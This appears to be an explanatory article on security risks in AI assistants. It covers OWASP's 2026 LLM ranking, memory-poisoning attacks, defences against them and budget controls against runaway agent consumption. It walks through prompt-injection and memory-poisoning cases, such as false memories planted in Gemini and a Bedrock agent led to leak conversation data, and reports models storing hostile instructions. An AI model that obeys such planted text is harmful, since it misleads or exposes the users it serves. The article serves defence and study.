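In the retrieval version, deleting the email is enough if the index also drops it. Once the assistant has memory, Ana has to find a memory entry that may look like one of her own preferences and may no longer mention the email. The entry may have no effect for months if she doesn't raise the subject it concerns.

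An assistant with tools but no memory is still dangerous, because it can forward a folder of invoices in one session. Memory matters more for harm that builds up, such as a biased recommendation or a small extra charge on each booking. In the exposure model, needless status checks cost $20 over ten of Ana's bookings without caching. If the same memory entry reached 50 colleagues with similar travel habits, no single booking would look alarming, but the expected total would be about $1,000 without caching or $114 with it.

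The last version is also the hardest to clean up. If the office deletes the entry from Ana's assistant while a colleague's assistant still has a copy, the next message between them can restore the entry. The office would have to stop the assistants from exchanging messages and writing to shared memory until it had checked them all.

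## What do incident records show?

Incident records show that attackers and companies plant hostile text in real AI products, but they don't show whether poisoned memories cause more harm than leaked instructions. OWASP used the largest collection of incidents for its 2026 ranking of LLM risks. Unbounded consumption, OWASP's name for attacks and faults that use computing resources without limit, rose from tenth place to sixth. System prompt leakage became hidden context exposure and fell from seventh in 2025 to eighth. Practitioners' votes counted for much more than incidents in both placements.

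### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

OWASP based its earlier rankings on the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. For the 2026 edition, it also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them. Practitioners' votes made up three quarters of the ranking's weight and the incidents one quarter. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leads did not want "one noisy year of data" to outweigh practitioners' judgement.

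| Risk | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or autonomy than a task needs) | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
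| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

Some published lists have the order wrong. The table in Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* puts hidden context exposure ninth and unbounded consumption tenth, although the article's text says that unbounded consumption rose four places. The order above matches SC Media's article, which OWASP helped to produce, and the list in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), which a blogger on a Taiwanese developer site compiled from OWASP's PDF. The blogger also found that on 12 August OWASP's main project page still showed the 2025 list and stated that no newer version existed.

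A quarter of the weight can move a risk a few places. Suppose OWASP had given each risk the score

¾ × place in the vote + ¼ × place by incidents

with the lowest score ranking first. Misinformation did badly in the vote but came near the top of the incident record. If those places were tenth and second, its score would be 8, compared with 10 if the incidents had agreed with the vote.

OWASP can't have used exactly this method, because it would not have put prompt injection first. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that incidents alone would have put it outside the top ten. Ranking eleventh or lower on incidents would give it a score of at least 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, on which Invicti says the vote and the incidents fully agree, would score 2 if it came second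 in both, and would rank above prompt injection. OWASP may have averaged something other than places, such as points, so that a large lead in the vote could outweigh a low ranking on incidents. It may also have allowed for its belief that the record undercounts prompt injection. Invicti calls that belief the main reason prompt injection stayed first.

### Why consumption rose and hidden context fell

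Help Net Security attributes the rise of OWASP's unbounded consumption entry to practitioners taking the exhaustion of resources and budgets more seriously. According to Invicti, the 2026 entry shifted its emphasis to cost asymmetry, meaning that an attacker can spend almost nothing and make the operator pay for a lot of computation. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can lead to "dozens or hundreds of operations", including repeated model calls, queries to outside services and new cloud workloads.

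Practitioners may be well placed to judge this risk, because companies have little reason to report an unexpectedly large bill to a public database. But their votes may also reflect the publicity that chained-call attacks received in 2026. Sixth place is therefore evidence of how worried practitioners are, but it doesn't establish that the attacks became more common.

Hidden context exposure fell one place because unbounded consumption and misinformation overtook it, while improper output handling dropped below it. This doesn't mean that leaks became less harmful or less frequent. OWASP also widened the entry from system prompts to all hidden context, so the entry covered different things in the two editions.

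DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes a diagram in the new OWASP edition that places the risks in three concentric rings. The outer ring contains the ways into a system, which are prompt injection, the supply chain, and data and model poisoning. The middle ring contains weaknesses that make an attack worse, including hidden context exposure. Unbounded consumption, data disclosure and misinformation are at the centre, as the harms that an attack finally causes.

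### The defence effect

OWASP attributes the scarcity of prompt injection in the records to a "defense effect". It argues that security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" and the count understates the danger. That is plausible, but the same reasoning could apply to any risk with a low count. For example, someone could argue that leaked system prompts rarely appear in serious incidents because developers have learned to keep passwords out of them, so leaks should rank higher.

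The difficulty is that a count combines several quantities:

records = attempts × share that succeed × share that someone notices and reports

Three very different situations, with invented numbers, give the same result:

| Situation | Attempts | Share that succeed | Share reported | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| Few attackers | 200 | 50% | 10% | 10 |
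| Attacks that victims seldom notice | 1,000 | 50% | 2% | 10 |

OWASP's explanation requires something like the first row. The count of public incidents can't support that explanation, so OWASP would need other evidence, such as logs of blocked attempts or a comparison showing that poorly defended applications suffer more successful attacks.

Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their prompt injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, better detection by models is unlikely to explain the low count. Controls outside the model could still explain it, for example by denying a compromised agent permission to send email. But in the laboratory tests described earlier, commercial models often stored hostile text from documents, so defences are unlikely to stop nearly every attempt in ordinary use.

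The way incidents are classified could also lower the count for prompt injection. Suppose hidden text in a shared document makes Ana's assistant send her invoices to a stranger. Her employer discovers the leak and reports it, perhaps without ever finding the hidden text. A classifier would reasonably file the report under sensitive information disclosure, because it describes only the damage at the centre of OWASP's diagram and omits the attack in the outer ring. Such incidents would make prompt injection look rare even if nobody had defended against it.

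Ranking prompt injection first is still defensible, because it works against many systems and every application that reads outside text is exposed to it. These reasons for a high ranking are stronger than an argument based on missing incidents.

### Leaks and poisoned memories in the same records

The incident corpus can't show whether leaks or poisoned memories do more harm, partly because OWASP's list has no separate entry for memory poisoning. Invicti reports that the prompt injection entry now includes instructions that persist in memory. According to SC Media, the entry on vector and embedding weaknesses covers the technology behind AI memory. Eric writes that data and model poisoning, a third entry, can also occur when a system takes in documents for later retrieval. A poisoned memory could therefore fall under any of the three entries, and no entry's total would be a count of poisoned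 memories.

OWASP also limits this list to models that serve as components of an application. For models that have tools and carry memory between sessions, the project leads refer readers to the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. That list includes memory and context poisoning. Because OWASP ranks that risk mainly there, comparing it with hidden context exposure's eighth place on this list would make little sense.

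People also tend to discover system prompt extraction sooner than memory poisoning. Someone who extracts a system prompt knows at once and may post it online, as Kevin Liu did with Bing Chat's instructions. A user whose assistant has a poisoned memory may notice nothing for months, and by then may be unable to show where the false entry came from.

Vendors' policies also affect the records, because a vulnerability database is less likely to list a problem that the vendor doesn't regard as a vulnerability, such as Rehberger's maintenance-notice attack on ChatGPT. These databases can also list a flaw before anyone has exploited it, so some of the 7,714 records are not incidents in the strict sense.

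OWASP excluded 1,075 records, about 14% of the total, because they lacked enough detail to sort. If reports of poisoned memory are unusually vague because the poisoning happened long before the incident, OWASP will have excluded a larger share of them than of other reports. Even a complete count would not measure severity, since a leaked rule about jokes would count the same as a stolen customer database.

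The corpus is more useful for finding problems that practitioners have underestimated. A large number of recorded misinformation incidents is hard to dismiss, however many went unrecorded, but a small number of recorded incidents for another risk is much weaker evidence that the risk is small.

### What researchers demonstrated

Individual cases show more clearly how memory poisoning works in deployed products, but many of them are researchers' demonstrations. In February 2025, Rehberger showed on his Embrace The Red blog that a document could plant false memories in Google's Gemini. He uploaded the document himself and asked for a summary. The document contained hidden instructions for Gemini to save false details about the user if the user later replied with a common word such as "yes". When he did, Gemini recorded that he was 102 years old, believed the Earth was flat and lived in a simulated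 world like the one in *The Matrix*.

The delay helped the attack bypass a safeguard. Gemini was less likely to use its tools while processing an untrusted document, but the user's reply made the later request to save a memory appear to come from the user. Dash and colleagues' conditional commands use the same idea.

Google rated the likelihood and impact of the attack as low. An attacker would have to get a user to summarise a hostile document and then reply in a suitable way, and Gemini displayed a notice when it saved a memory. Summarising other people's documents is one of the main uses of an assistant, so the first condition is not very demanding. The notice offers more protection, provided the user reads it and realises that the new memory is false.

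In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack through compaction. Its researchers built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for creating agents on Amazon's cloud, and turned on the memory feature. This feature summarises each session and supplies the summary to later ones. The attack had four stages:

- The user gave the assistant a link to a hostile web page, and the assistant fetched the page.
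- At the end of the session, Bedrock asked a model to summarise the conversation, including the text of the page. Forged formatting marks made part of that text look like instructions for writing the summary.
- The model included the attacker's instructions in the summary, which Bedrock stored.
- In a later session, Bedrock placed the summary in the agent's instructions. The agent then sent details of the user's conversation to the attacker by adding them to a web address that it opened.

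The user saw a normal booking conversation during the attack. Amazon responded that Bedrock's built-in protections, including a step that screens the user's input and a filter for prompt attacks, could stop it. The demonstration therefore shows what can happen when an agent lacks effective screening. Unit 42 built the victim's agent itself, so the case is not evidence that criminals have used the method.

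Researchers demonstrated two other well-known attacks that DCOD mentions, the theft of a Slack login code through Microsoft 365 Copilot and the extraction of whole databases through Supabase, a database service connected to the coding tool Cursor. These are good evidence of a weakness but shouldn't count as attacks on real customers.

### What companies and attackers have done

The best evidence of memory poisoning in ordinary use comes from a Microsoft study of marketing prompts. *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (February 2026), by Microsoft's Defender researchers, examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. It reports more than 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, intended to influence what an assistant remembered. Many of the links were behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons described earlier.

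The companies were ordinary businesses, and some probably saw the technique as a form of search-engine optimisation. Microsoft found free tools that generate such links, including a package that adds the buttons to a website, so the practice takes little expertise and is easy to copy. The motive is also much clearer than in attacks that run up an operator's bill, because a company benefits directly when an assistant recommends it.

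Microsoft's figures count attempts, not how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the instruction or how many later recommendations changed. The number of people affected would fall at each of these steps. Microsoft also said that it had added protections to Copilot and could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour people had reported. However, the figures cover only 60 days of email, and a button on a popular website could reach many readers who never receive such a link by email.

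Attackers have also compromised assistants' tools without relying on memory. DCOD describes an unofficial package called postmark-mcp, which connected agents to an email service. It secretly added a recipient to outgoing messages and intercepted the email of about 300 organisations. No public case of memory poisoning has clearly caused harm on this scale, and the attack didn't depend on giving the model false information. In another case, an attacker inserted destructive instructions into Amazon Q's extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, but a syntax error prevented them from working.

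### Budget overruns

Khan's 2026 catalogue of agent budget overruns contains 63 cases. A catalogue of this kind can show that agents overspend, but it can't show how often without a count of the runs that stayed within budget. Cohen points out in ReversingLabs that an agent can get caught in a loop without being attacked, so an overrun isn't necessarily the result of an attack.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a customer meant to waste the provider's money. In a case like Yu and colleagues' endless status checks, the tool replies, repeated calls and final bill could be identical either way. An operator who records each call and the text that led to it can at least find where the loop began, though not always what the customer intended.

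## What protects memory from poisoning?

No single defence reliably keeps malicious content out of memory, so a developer needs several. They can act at four points: before the model reads outside text, when the system writes a memory, when it retrieves one, and when the agent acts on it. The most dependable defence is a permission check that works the same way whatever the memory contains.

Suppose a stranger emails Ana to say that her firm's accounts department has a new address for hotel invoices. The email contains no instructions and doesn't mention AI. If her assistant stores the claim, it may send her next invoice to the stranger.

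### Filters on incoming text

The earliest defence is a detector that reads each document before the assistant does. Dash and colleagues ran four detectors, all built to catch prompt injection, on their memory attacks and on 2,997 harmless examples:

| Detector | All attacks caught | False alarms | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
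| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter LLM as its detector, did best but still missed more than half of the attacks that look like ordinary information. Adapting the detectors to memory poisoning barely helped. PIGuard's detection rate rose to 47.67%, but its false-alarm rate also rose, to 5.33%. PromptArmor's detection rate fell to 61.60%.

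Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a burden when attacks are rare. If one document in 1,000 is hostile, PromptArmor would raise about 15 false alarms for every attack it caught.

Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap in detection between commands and plausible claims. PromptArmor, this time running on an OpenAI model, caught 85% of their attack messages phrased as commands but only 6% of those phrased as false facts or polite requests. DataFilter caught none of the messages.

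Better training can't completely fix a filter that checks only the text, because a genuine change-of-address email could use exactly the same words as a malicious one. The filter must either block both or let both through.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested false facts on Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops. For each of 120 questions from a memory benchmark, a model invented a wrong answer and wrote three short chat exchanges that stated it. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the invented answer was 15. Aegis screens text before storing it. This screening caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, but it rejected none of the 360 exchanges with false answers.

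Those memories made up 1.2% of the store but cut answer accuracy from 85% to 30%. The attacker was assumed to know the questions in advance, so a stranger who had to guess Ana's future requests would probably do less damage. The screening result doesn't depend on that assumption.

Pulipaka and colleagues had more success with two other kinds of detector. One was a document scanner, an LLM used to find and remove the planted passage. The best version, running on Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 for locating the passage. The other was an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal values as it processes a document. With only 125 training documents, probes reached an AUROC above 0.95, meaning they ranked a random poisoned document above a random clean one more than 95% of the time.

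Both detectors looked for a passage designed to make the model store something. Ana's email contains no such passage, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the detectors would catch it. Probes also need access to the model's internals, which a company using a commercial model doesn't have. A probe trained on one model did no better than chance on another until the researchers aligned the two models' internal representations, which raised its AUROC to 0.74–0.85.

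### Instructions to the model

A developer can also use the system prompt to tell the model to ignore requests in documents to save memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a plain version of this instruction and an optimised one, which an automated method had repeatedly rewritten to resist attacks. They also tested the plain version combined with spotlighting, which puts markers around outside text and reminds the model not to form memories from it.

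They then repeated their search for attack text against the defended prompts, which produced an adapted attack. The write rates for false memories about the user, with the model controlling its own memory tool, were:

| Model | Plain instruction | Optimised instruction | Optimised instruction, adapted attack | Plain instruction and spotlighting | Plain instruction and spotlighting, adapted attack |
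|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89.4% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |

The plain instruction stopped every attack on Gemini but hardly any on the two GPT models. The optimised version seemed to work on all six models before the attacker adapted, but Kimi's write rate then rose from 6.2% to 64.6%. Spotlighting resisted the adapted attack much better on Kimi but worse on DeepSeek. Developers therefore need to test these defences on the exact model they use, and test again if they change models.

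The attacker needed the defended prompt to adapt the attack, so leaking the system prompt could do real harm here. The adapted attack sometimes did worse than the original, which suggests that the search was far from exhaustive and that a patient attacker could exceed some of these figures.

The plain and optimised instructions did not stop the models from saving memories when users asked directly. This is a limited test of usefulness, because assistants also learn useful information from documents without being told to remember it.

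### Rules for what enters memory

The remaining defences that apply when a memory is saved belong in the application's code, which can control what gets stored even if the email has already misled the model. The simplest is a narrow rule about what to save. A rule to save only preferences that Ana states herself would keep out the new accounts address, whereas a rule to save anything important would let it in. The assistant would then look up the address in the company directory whenever it needed it.

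A narrow rule also loses useful memories. If a colleague emailed that a conference had moved to May, the assistant would not remember the change. It could still search Ana's mailbox for the date, so it would often lose only some speed and convenience. The loss is greater for habits that Ana never states, such as always choosing the early train.

Torres and colleagues built a more flexible gate called AM-Sentry, in which an LLM judge scores each proposed memory from 0 to 1 on several points and ordinary code makes the decision. In the middle of its three levels of strictness, the code calculates

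usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

where u is the memory's likely future use, r its reliability, t how closely it resembles an instruction and o how trustworthy its origin is. The memory is admitted if usefulness exceeds 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6.

Ana's email would pass easily. The scoring guide gives contact information a t of 0.1 and an untrusted email an o of 0.2, so the email's vulnerability is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the judge considers the address essential, the email's usefulness is at least 0.6, even with a reliability of zero. An explicit instruction in a client's email would also pass, with a vulnerability of 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5. This helps explain why the middle level still let through at least 70% of the attacks on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the models it helped most.

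At the strictest level, a judge assesses each memory on seven criteria, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour and whether it contradicts other memories. Memories with too high a risk of harm are rejected outright, and a second judge looks for signs that the text manipulated the first. This reduced the average write rate from about 98% to 15% on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, 77% of the attacks were still written to memory.

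Adding a second screen at retrieval brought the success rate of the whole attack below 12% on the three larger models and to 20% on Llama. The agent's answers became only slightly less useful. In one memory design, their overlap with reference answers, scored from 0 to 1, fell by 0.01–0.04 on most models. But the researchers chose the weights by intuition and did not test an attacker who knew about AM-Sentry. Given what happened to Kimi's optimised instruction, 12% is probably an underestimate.

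Asking a model how much it trusts a memory can produce a filter that is too strict or too lenient. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* tested a trust score that combined a model's assessment with checks on code and known attack phrases. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 proposed memories, which kept out poisoned entries but left the store empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, and 54 of those were poisoned.

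All 54 accepted memories had the maximum trust score of 1.0, and no rejected one scored above 0.4. Any threshold between those values would have accepted the same memories, and a retrieval filter using the same scores would have let them all through. Both models are old, but a newer one could also give a well-written falsehood a high score.

### Labels that survive a summary

A provenance label records where a memory came from. For Ana's email, the application would store the sender's address, the date, the message ID and a note that the message came from outside the company. The application has to write this label itself, because the model can't reliably tell sources apart and the sender can claim to be from the accounts department.

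One objection to labels is that summaries destroy them. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a web page mentions a workflow to resume later, and the model's summary describes it as the user's own. In tests based on office and banking tasks, 95.8–100% of the summarised memories presented outside text as something with more authority, such as the user's history. Most of the summarising models were small and are now old.

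Their answer is to keep the label in a separate field that the model can't edit, and to give each claim in a summary no more authority than its least trusted source:

authority of a claim ≤ min(authority of its sources)

Suppose the assistant summarises a session in which Ana discussed her travel budget and also received the email. The system still trusts her €180 limit as her own statement and treats the new accounts address as an outside claim. If it can't tell which source supports a claim, it gives the claim the trust level of the least trusted source. This is safer, but it will sometimes downgrade something Ana actually said.

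Writing the source into the memory's text doesn't work nearly as well. In one test, Xu and colleagues told Qwen2.5-3B to include readable notes about sources, and 96.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 86.7% without the notes. The test had only 30 attacks, so the increase may be chance, but the notes provided no protection.

Labels also let the application keep separate stores. It could load Ana's own preferences in every session and search a second store of outside claims only when a task requires it, showing the source of anything it finds. Each employee would have their own stores, so a colleague could not influence Ana's assistant by talking to theirs. Dash and colleagues recommend isolating sources this way but did not test it.

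### Approval, expiry and rollback

The application can ask Ana to approve an outside claim before moving it into the trusted store. A useful request would show the exact claim and the outside address that sent it, and point out that the company directory lists a different address for accounts. Without that comparison, she might approve a plausible email as readily as the model would. A notice that reads only "memory updated" gives her little to judge.

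If Ana ignores the request, the claim can expire after, say, 30 days, which limits how many sessions it can affect. But true claims expire too, and an attacker can send another email. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a more selective version, DREAM, which gradually weakens suspicious memories and reinforces harmless ones. DREAM still has to identify the suspicious memories, and it may miss a plausible false address.

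Rollback removes poison after someone discovers it. Because the label contains the message's identifier, the application can find every memory that came from the stranger's email, including any summary that includes the claim. Karunanidhi used recorded identifiers to restore a poisoned store to its exact clean state between experiments. An operator's job is harder because no one supplies a list of the poisoned entries. Without good labels, the operator may have to restore a backup from before the email arrived and lose everything Ana's assistant has learned since. Neither method can recall an invoice that the assistant has already sent.

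Marking a memory as invalid may not be enough to stop its use. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems that developers add to agents (Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem and Cognee). They gave each system an old policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question. In one scenario, the old policy allowed a single reviewer to approve a software release and the new policy forbade it.

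None of the five systems enforced the policy change in every case. Some never recorded that the old policy was invalid. Others marked it invalid but hid the mark from the application, or showed the mark but still returned the old policy. Two systems returned both the old and new policies, ranked the old one first in every scenario, and led agents to the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. By default, Mem0 withheld policies that had an expiry mark, but when it had to infer a change from ordinary text, it added the new policy without retiring the old one.

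No attacker wrote the old policy, so checking its source would not have revealed the problem. Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks each memory's validity when the agent reads it and withholds any that the system has marked as revoked or that conflict with their replacements. After rolling back a poisoned entry, an office should therefore ask its assistant a related question to check that the entry no longer comes back.

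### Screening at retrieval

If the false address stays in the store, the application can still rank it below trusted memories. Karunanidhi tested a ranking that adds a bonus for trusted sources to the usual score for similarity. A trusted memory beats an untrusted one as long as the untrusted one's advantage in similarity is less than

0.7 × trust weight ÷ similarity weight

where 0.7 is the difference in trust score between the user's own conversations and outside text. With Aegis's original weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the limit was 0.175. The false memories had an advantage of 0.32 because they repeated the wording of the questions, so the defence made almost no difference. Accuracy was 31.7% with it and 30% without.

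Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 moved the limit to 0.544, and accuracy rose to 47.5%. But these weights nearly always excluded untrusted memories. In another test, with no attack, the correct answers came from an untrusted source, and accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. In Ana's case, the weights would exclude both a false accounts address and the real dates of her conference, because both came from outside emails. An attacker could also hide true information by getting it labelled as untrusted.

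Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved memories can come from untrusted sources, but did not build this. To affect the original attack, the limit would have to be below three, because only three of the 15 retrieved memories were false. A limit of one would still let in the best-matching false memory, though trusted memories would then outnumber it.

A screen that inspects one memory at a time can also miss harmful records. Wang and colleagues found that some records do harm only when the system retrieves them together or when a later request triggers them.

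Retrieval screens can also reject harmless memories when nobody is attacking. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on harmless conversations, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One defence asked the model to approve each memory before using it. The model rejected only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but the system retrieved ten for each question, so 14.9% of the questions lost at least one. In a sample of 50 rejections, a blind reviewer found a good reason for only two.

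Accuracy did not measurably fall, perhaps because most of the missing memories weren't needed. The margin of error was several percentage points, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. The screen added 3.0% to the agent's token use, while a check on each message before storage added 1.5% and blocked only 0.4% of messages. The provenance check added no overhead, but every message came from the user, so there was nothing for it to flag. It would flag far more in an assistant that regularly reads outside email.

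### Permission checks at the action

Suppose every earlier defence fails, and the assistant prepares to send Ana's invoice to the false address. The application can still refuse to send it. The gate that Xu and colleagues built works in four steps:

1. It classifies the action by its possible consequences. Sending an email has an outside effect, so it needs more authority than reading one.
2. It finds the memories that supplied the details, here the recipient's address.
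3. It takes the authority of the least trusted of those memories.
4. It compares that authority with what the action requires, and then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

Purchases, password changes and actions with effects outside the system all require the user's confirmation. The false address has only the authority of an outside email, so the gate holds the message until Ana confirms it. If she approved invoices to the real accounts address in January, that approval doesn't apply to a different recipient. Even if the system had mislabelled the false address as part of Ana's own history, the gate would still require her confirmation, because an address's presence in her history doesn't count as approval to send to it.

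The gate is ordinary code, like the bank server that enforces the $5,000 limit, so its checks don't depend on how persuasive the memory is. Poisoned memory can change the model's requests without changing which ones the application permits.

In a test on a local web server with 20 attacks and five legitimate tasks, all 20 attacks succeeded when there was no defence. A content filter cut their success rate to 30% but blocked all five legitimate tasks. The gate stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate task. This result is partly due to how the test defined success. An attack counted as successful only if an outside memory led to a risky action without permission, which is exactly what the gate forbids.

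The tests with damaged labels are more informative. When 20% of the source labels were missing, the gate still stopped every attack, but only 81.4% of the legitimate tasks succeeded. The share of attacks that succeeded was 8.8% when 10% of the confirmations were forged, and 11.2% when the system understated the risk of 10% of actions. An operator therefore has to protect the records of confirmations and risk levels as carefully as the memory itself.

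People may also tire of confirmation requests and start clicking yes without reading. Asking before an action, instead of each time the assistant saves a fact, should help. An assistant may save dozens of facts for every invoice it sends to a new address, and Ana can judge a specific recipient and attachment more easily than an isolated fact. The application can also let her approve a limited group of actions together, such as hotel bookings under €180 a night for one trip. But Xu and colleagues did not test whether people grow careless, and their guarantee doesn't cover cases where an attacker tricks the user into giving a real confirmation.

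A permission check can't correct bad advice. If a false memory makes the assistant recommend a dishonest travel company, Ana may call the company herself, leaving the application no action to block. Showing the source beside the recommendation would give her a reason to check it. A permission check can also allow a harmful series of actions that each look harmless. If a planted preference makes the assistant look up a booking's status repeatedly, every lookup would be allowed because it only reads information, so the operator would need a limit on calls or spending to stop it.

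## What limits runaway consumption?

An operator can contain a runaway agent by setting a budget in tokens or money and checking it before every model call. Limiting the number of requests is much less effective, because one request can cost hundreds of times as much as another. Even a good budget mainly protects the operator's money, because an attacker can still use it up and leave legitimate users without service.

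### Sixty requests an hour

Suppose a company lets each customer send 60 requests an hour. A customer who asks 60 simple questions, at 2,000 tokens each, uses 120,000 tokens. A customer who gives an agent 60 tasks like the earlier 40-call chain, at 940,000 tokens each, uses 56.4 million tokens, 470 times as many, without exceeding the limit. At GPT-6 Astra's input price, the simple questions cost $1.20 and the agent tasks cost $564, or about $86 with perfect caching.

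Limiting the number of model calls would be better, since 60 calls would cover only one and a half tasks of 40 calls each. But a single call to GPT-6 Astra can fill a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, so 60 calls could still use about 63 million tokens.

OWASP's advice has moved in the same direction. In *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, OWASP told developers to keep inputs within a reasonable size, which does nothing against a 60-token puzzle that produces a 17,000-token answer. According to Invicti, the 2026 entry calls for spending caps, circuit breakers for agents and cost controls that count tokens. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP also advises limiting how many requests each source can send in a given period. That limit still helps against an ordinary flood of requests, but it can't be the only one.

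### What each control stops

Each control limits a different quantity, so an attack that one of them misses may run into another:

| Control | Attack it stops | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Output cap on each call | A puzzle that makes a model reason for minutes | A chain of many calls |
| Token quota for each user | One customer sending expensive requests all day | An attacker with many accounts |
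| Budget for each task | A tool that keeps prolonging a chain | Many tasks that each stay within budget |
| Limit on calls and repeated calls | Endless status checks | A few calls with huge results |
| Shortened tool results | Padding that the model rereads at every step | Many small results |
| Spending cap for the whole application | Any attack on the bill that the other controls miss | An attack meant to cause an outage |
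| Circuit breaker | A sudden departure from the expected cost | Waste that stays close to the expected cost |

Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, quoted by ReversingLabs, also recommends timeouts and limits on simultaneous work. These matter most to a company that runs its own model. The ThinkTrap attack slowed a small server by keeping about 40 long answers in progress. A limit of two simultaneous answers per account would have prevented this unless the attacker had about 20 accounts.

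A circuit breaker is code that halts an agent when its consumption departs too far from the plan. Ana's hotel booking normally takes four calls and 41,500 input tokens, so her employer might halt any booking that would exceed three times that many tokens. In the earlier example of a pending booking, where 36 status checks added 673,000 tokens, this breaker would stop the assistant before the sixth check.

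A limit on repeated calls would also catch this loop, but only if it counts calls to the same tool. A rule based on identical replies would miss a loop in which a busy staff directory reports a different number of pending updates each time.

Shortening tool results can remove text that later steps need. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling old tool results in an agent's history: keeping them in full, deleting them, and replacing them with short lists of facts, which ordinary code extracted without a model. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents completed only 2 with each of two providers when those results were deleted. With the lists, they completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. On a separate set of tasks, keeping everything cost 21–30% more than using the lists.

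### Reserving money before a call

A budget that looks only at past spending always notices too late. If Ana's task has $0.30 left and the next call costs $0.50, the operator learns of the overspend when the provider has already charged for it. The application can avoid this by reserving the most that the call could cost:

reservation = input tokens × input price + output cap × output price

The application makes the call only if the remaining budget covers the reservation, and it returns the unused part to the budget afterwards. The last call in Ana's booking reads 15,000 tokens. With an output cap of 4,000 tokens, the application must reserve $0.15 + $0.20 = $0.35 at GPT-6 Astra's prices. If $0.30 is left, it refuses the call, even though a reply of 100 tokens would bring the real cost to $0.155. A lower output cap therefore also makes a task budget more accurate.

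*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) measured how much money this method ties up. Across 5,190 calls, the amount reserved under the default estimate averaged 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5. Adapting the estimate to earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1. Counting the tokens exactly brought it close to 1 but added roughly one to two seconds to each call.

Several agents that share a budget can overspend even if each checks it first. Suppose a main agent has $1 left and starts five helpers. If all five check the balance at the same moment and then each make an $0.80 call, they spend $4 in total. Khan prevents this with affine ownership, a feature of the programming language Rust that lets a program use a value at most once. Splitting the budget among the helpers uses up the original, and a program that gives the same budget to two of them will not compile.

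In the test of this mistake, an unprotected Python program exceeded its budget in all 30 runs. Three carefully written alternatives never exceeded it, including a Python counter that let only one helper check the balance at a time. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter worked as well as the Rust version. So the special type protects against a programmer's error but adds little if the programmer writes the counter correctly. None of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue of overruns is written in Rust. The protection also doesn't extend to agents running in separate processes.

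Khan also excludes reasoning models from the guarantee, arguing that providers may bill for hidden reasoning beyond the output cap. According to OpenAI's documentation, reasoning counts towards its output limit, so the gap depends on the provider and the setting. Operators should check whether the cap covers reasoning before relying on a reservation.

### Limits on growth and rewards for progress

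Zhang and colleagues built four checks that run before an application sends a tool result back to the model. At their middle setting, the checks stop a session in these cases:

- A prompt exceeds 20,000 tokens, or the session exceeds 50,000.
- The prompt grows by more than 10,000 tokens between calls, or by more than 2,000 tokens and three times the length of the first prompt.
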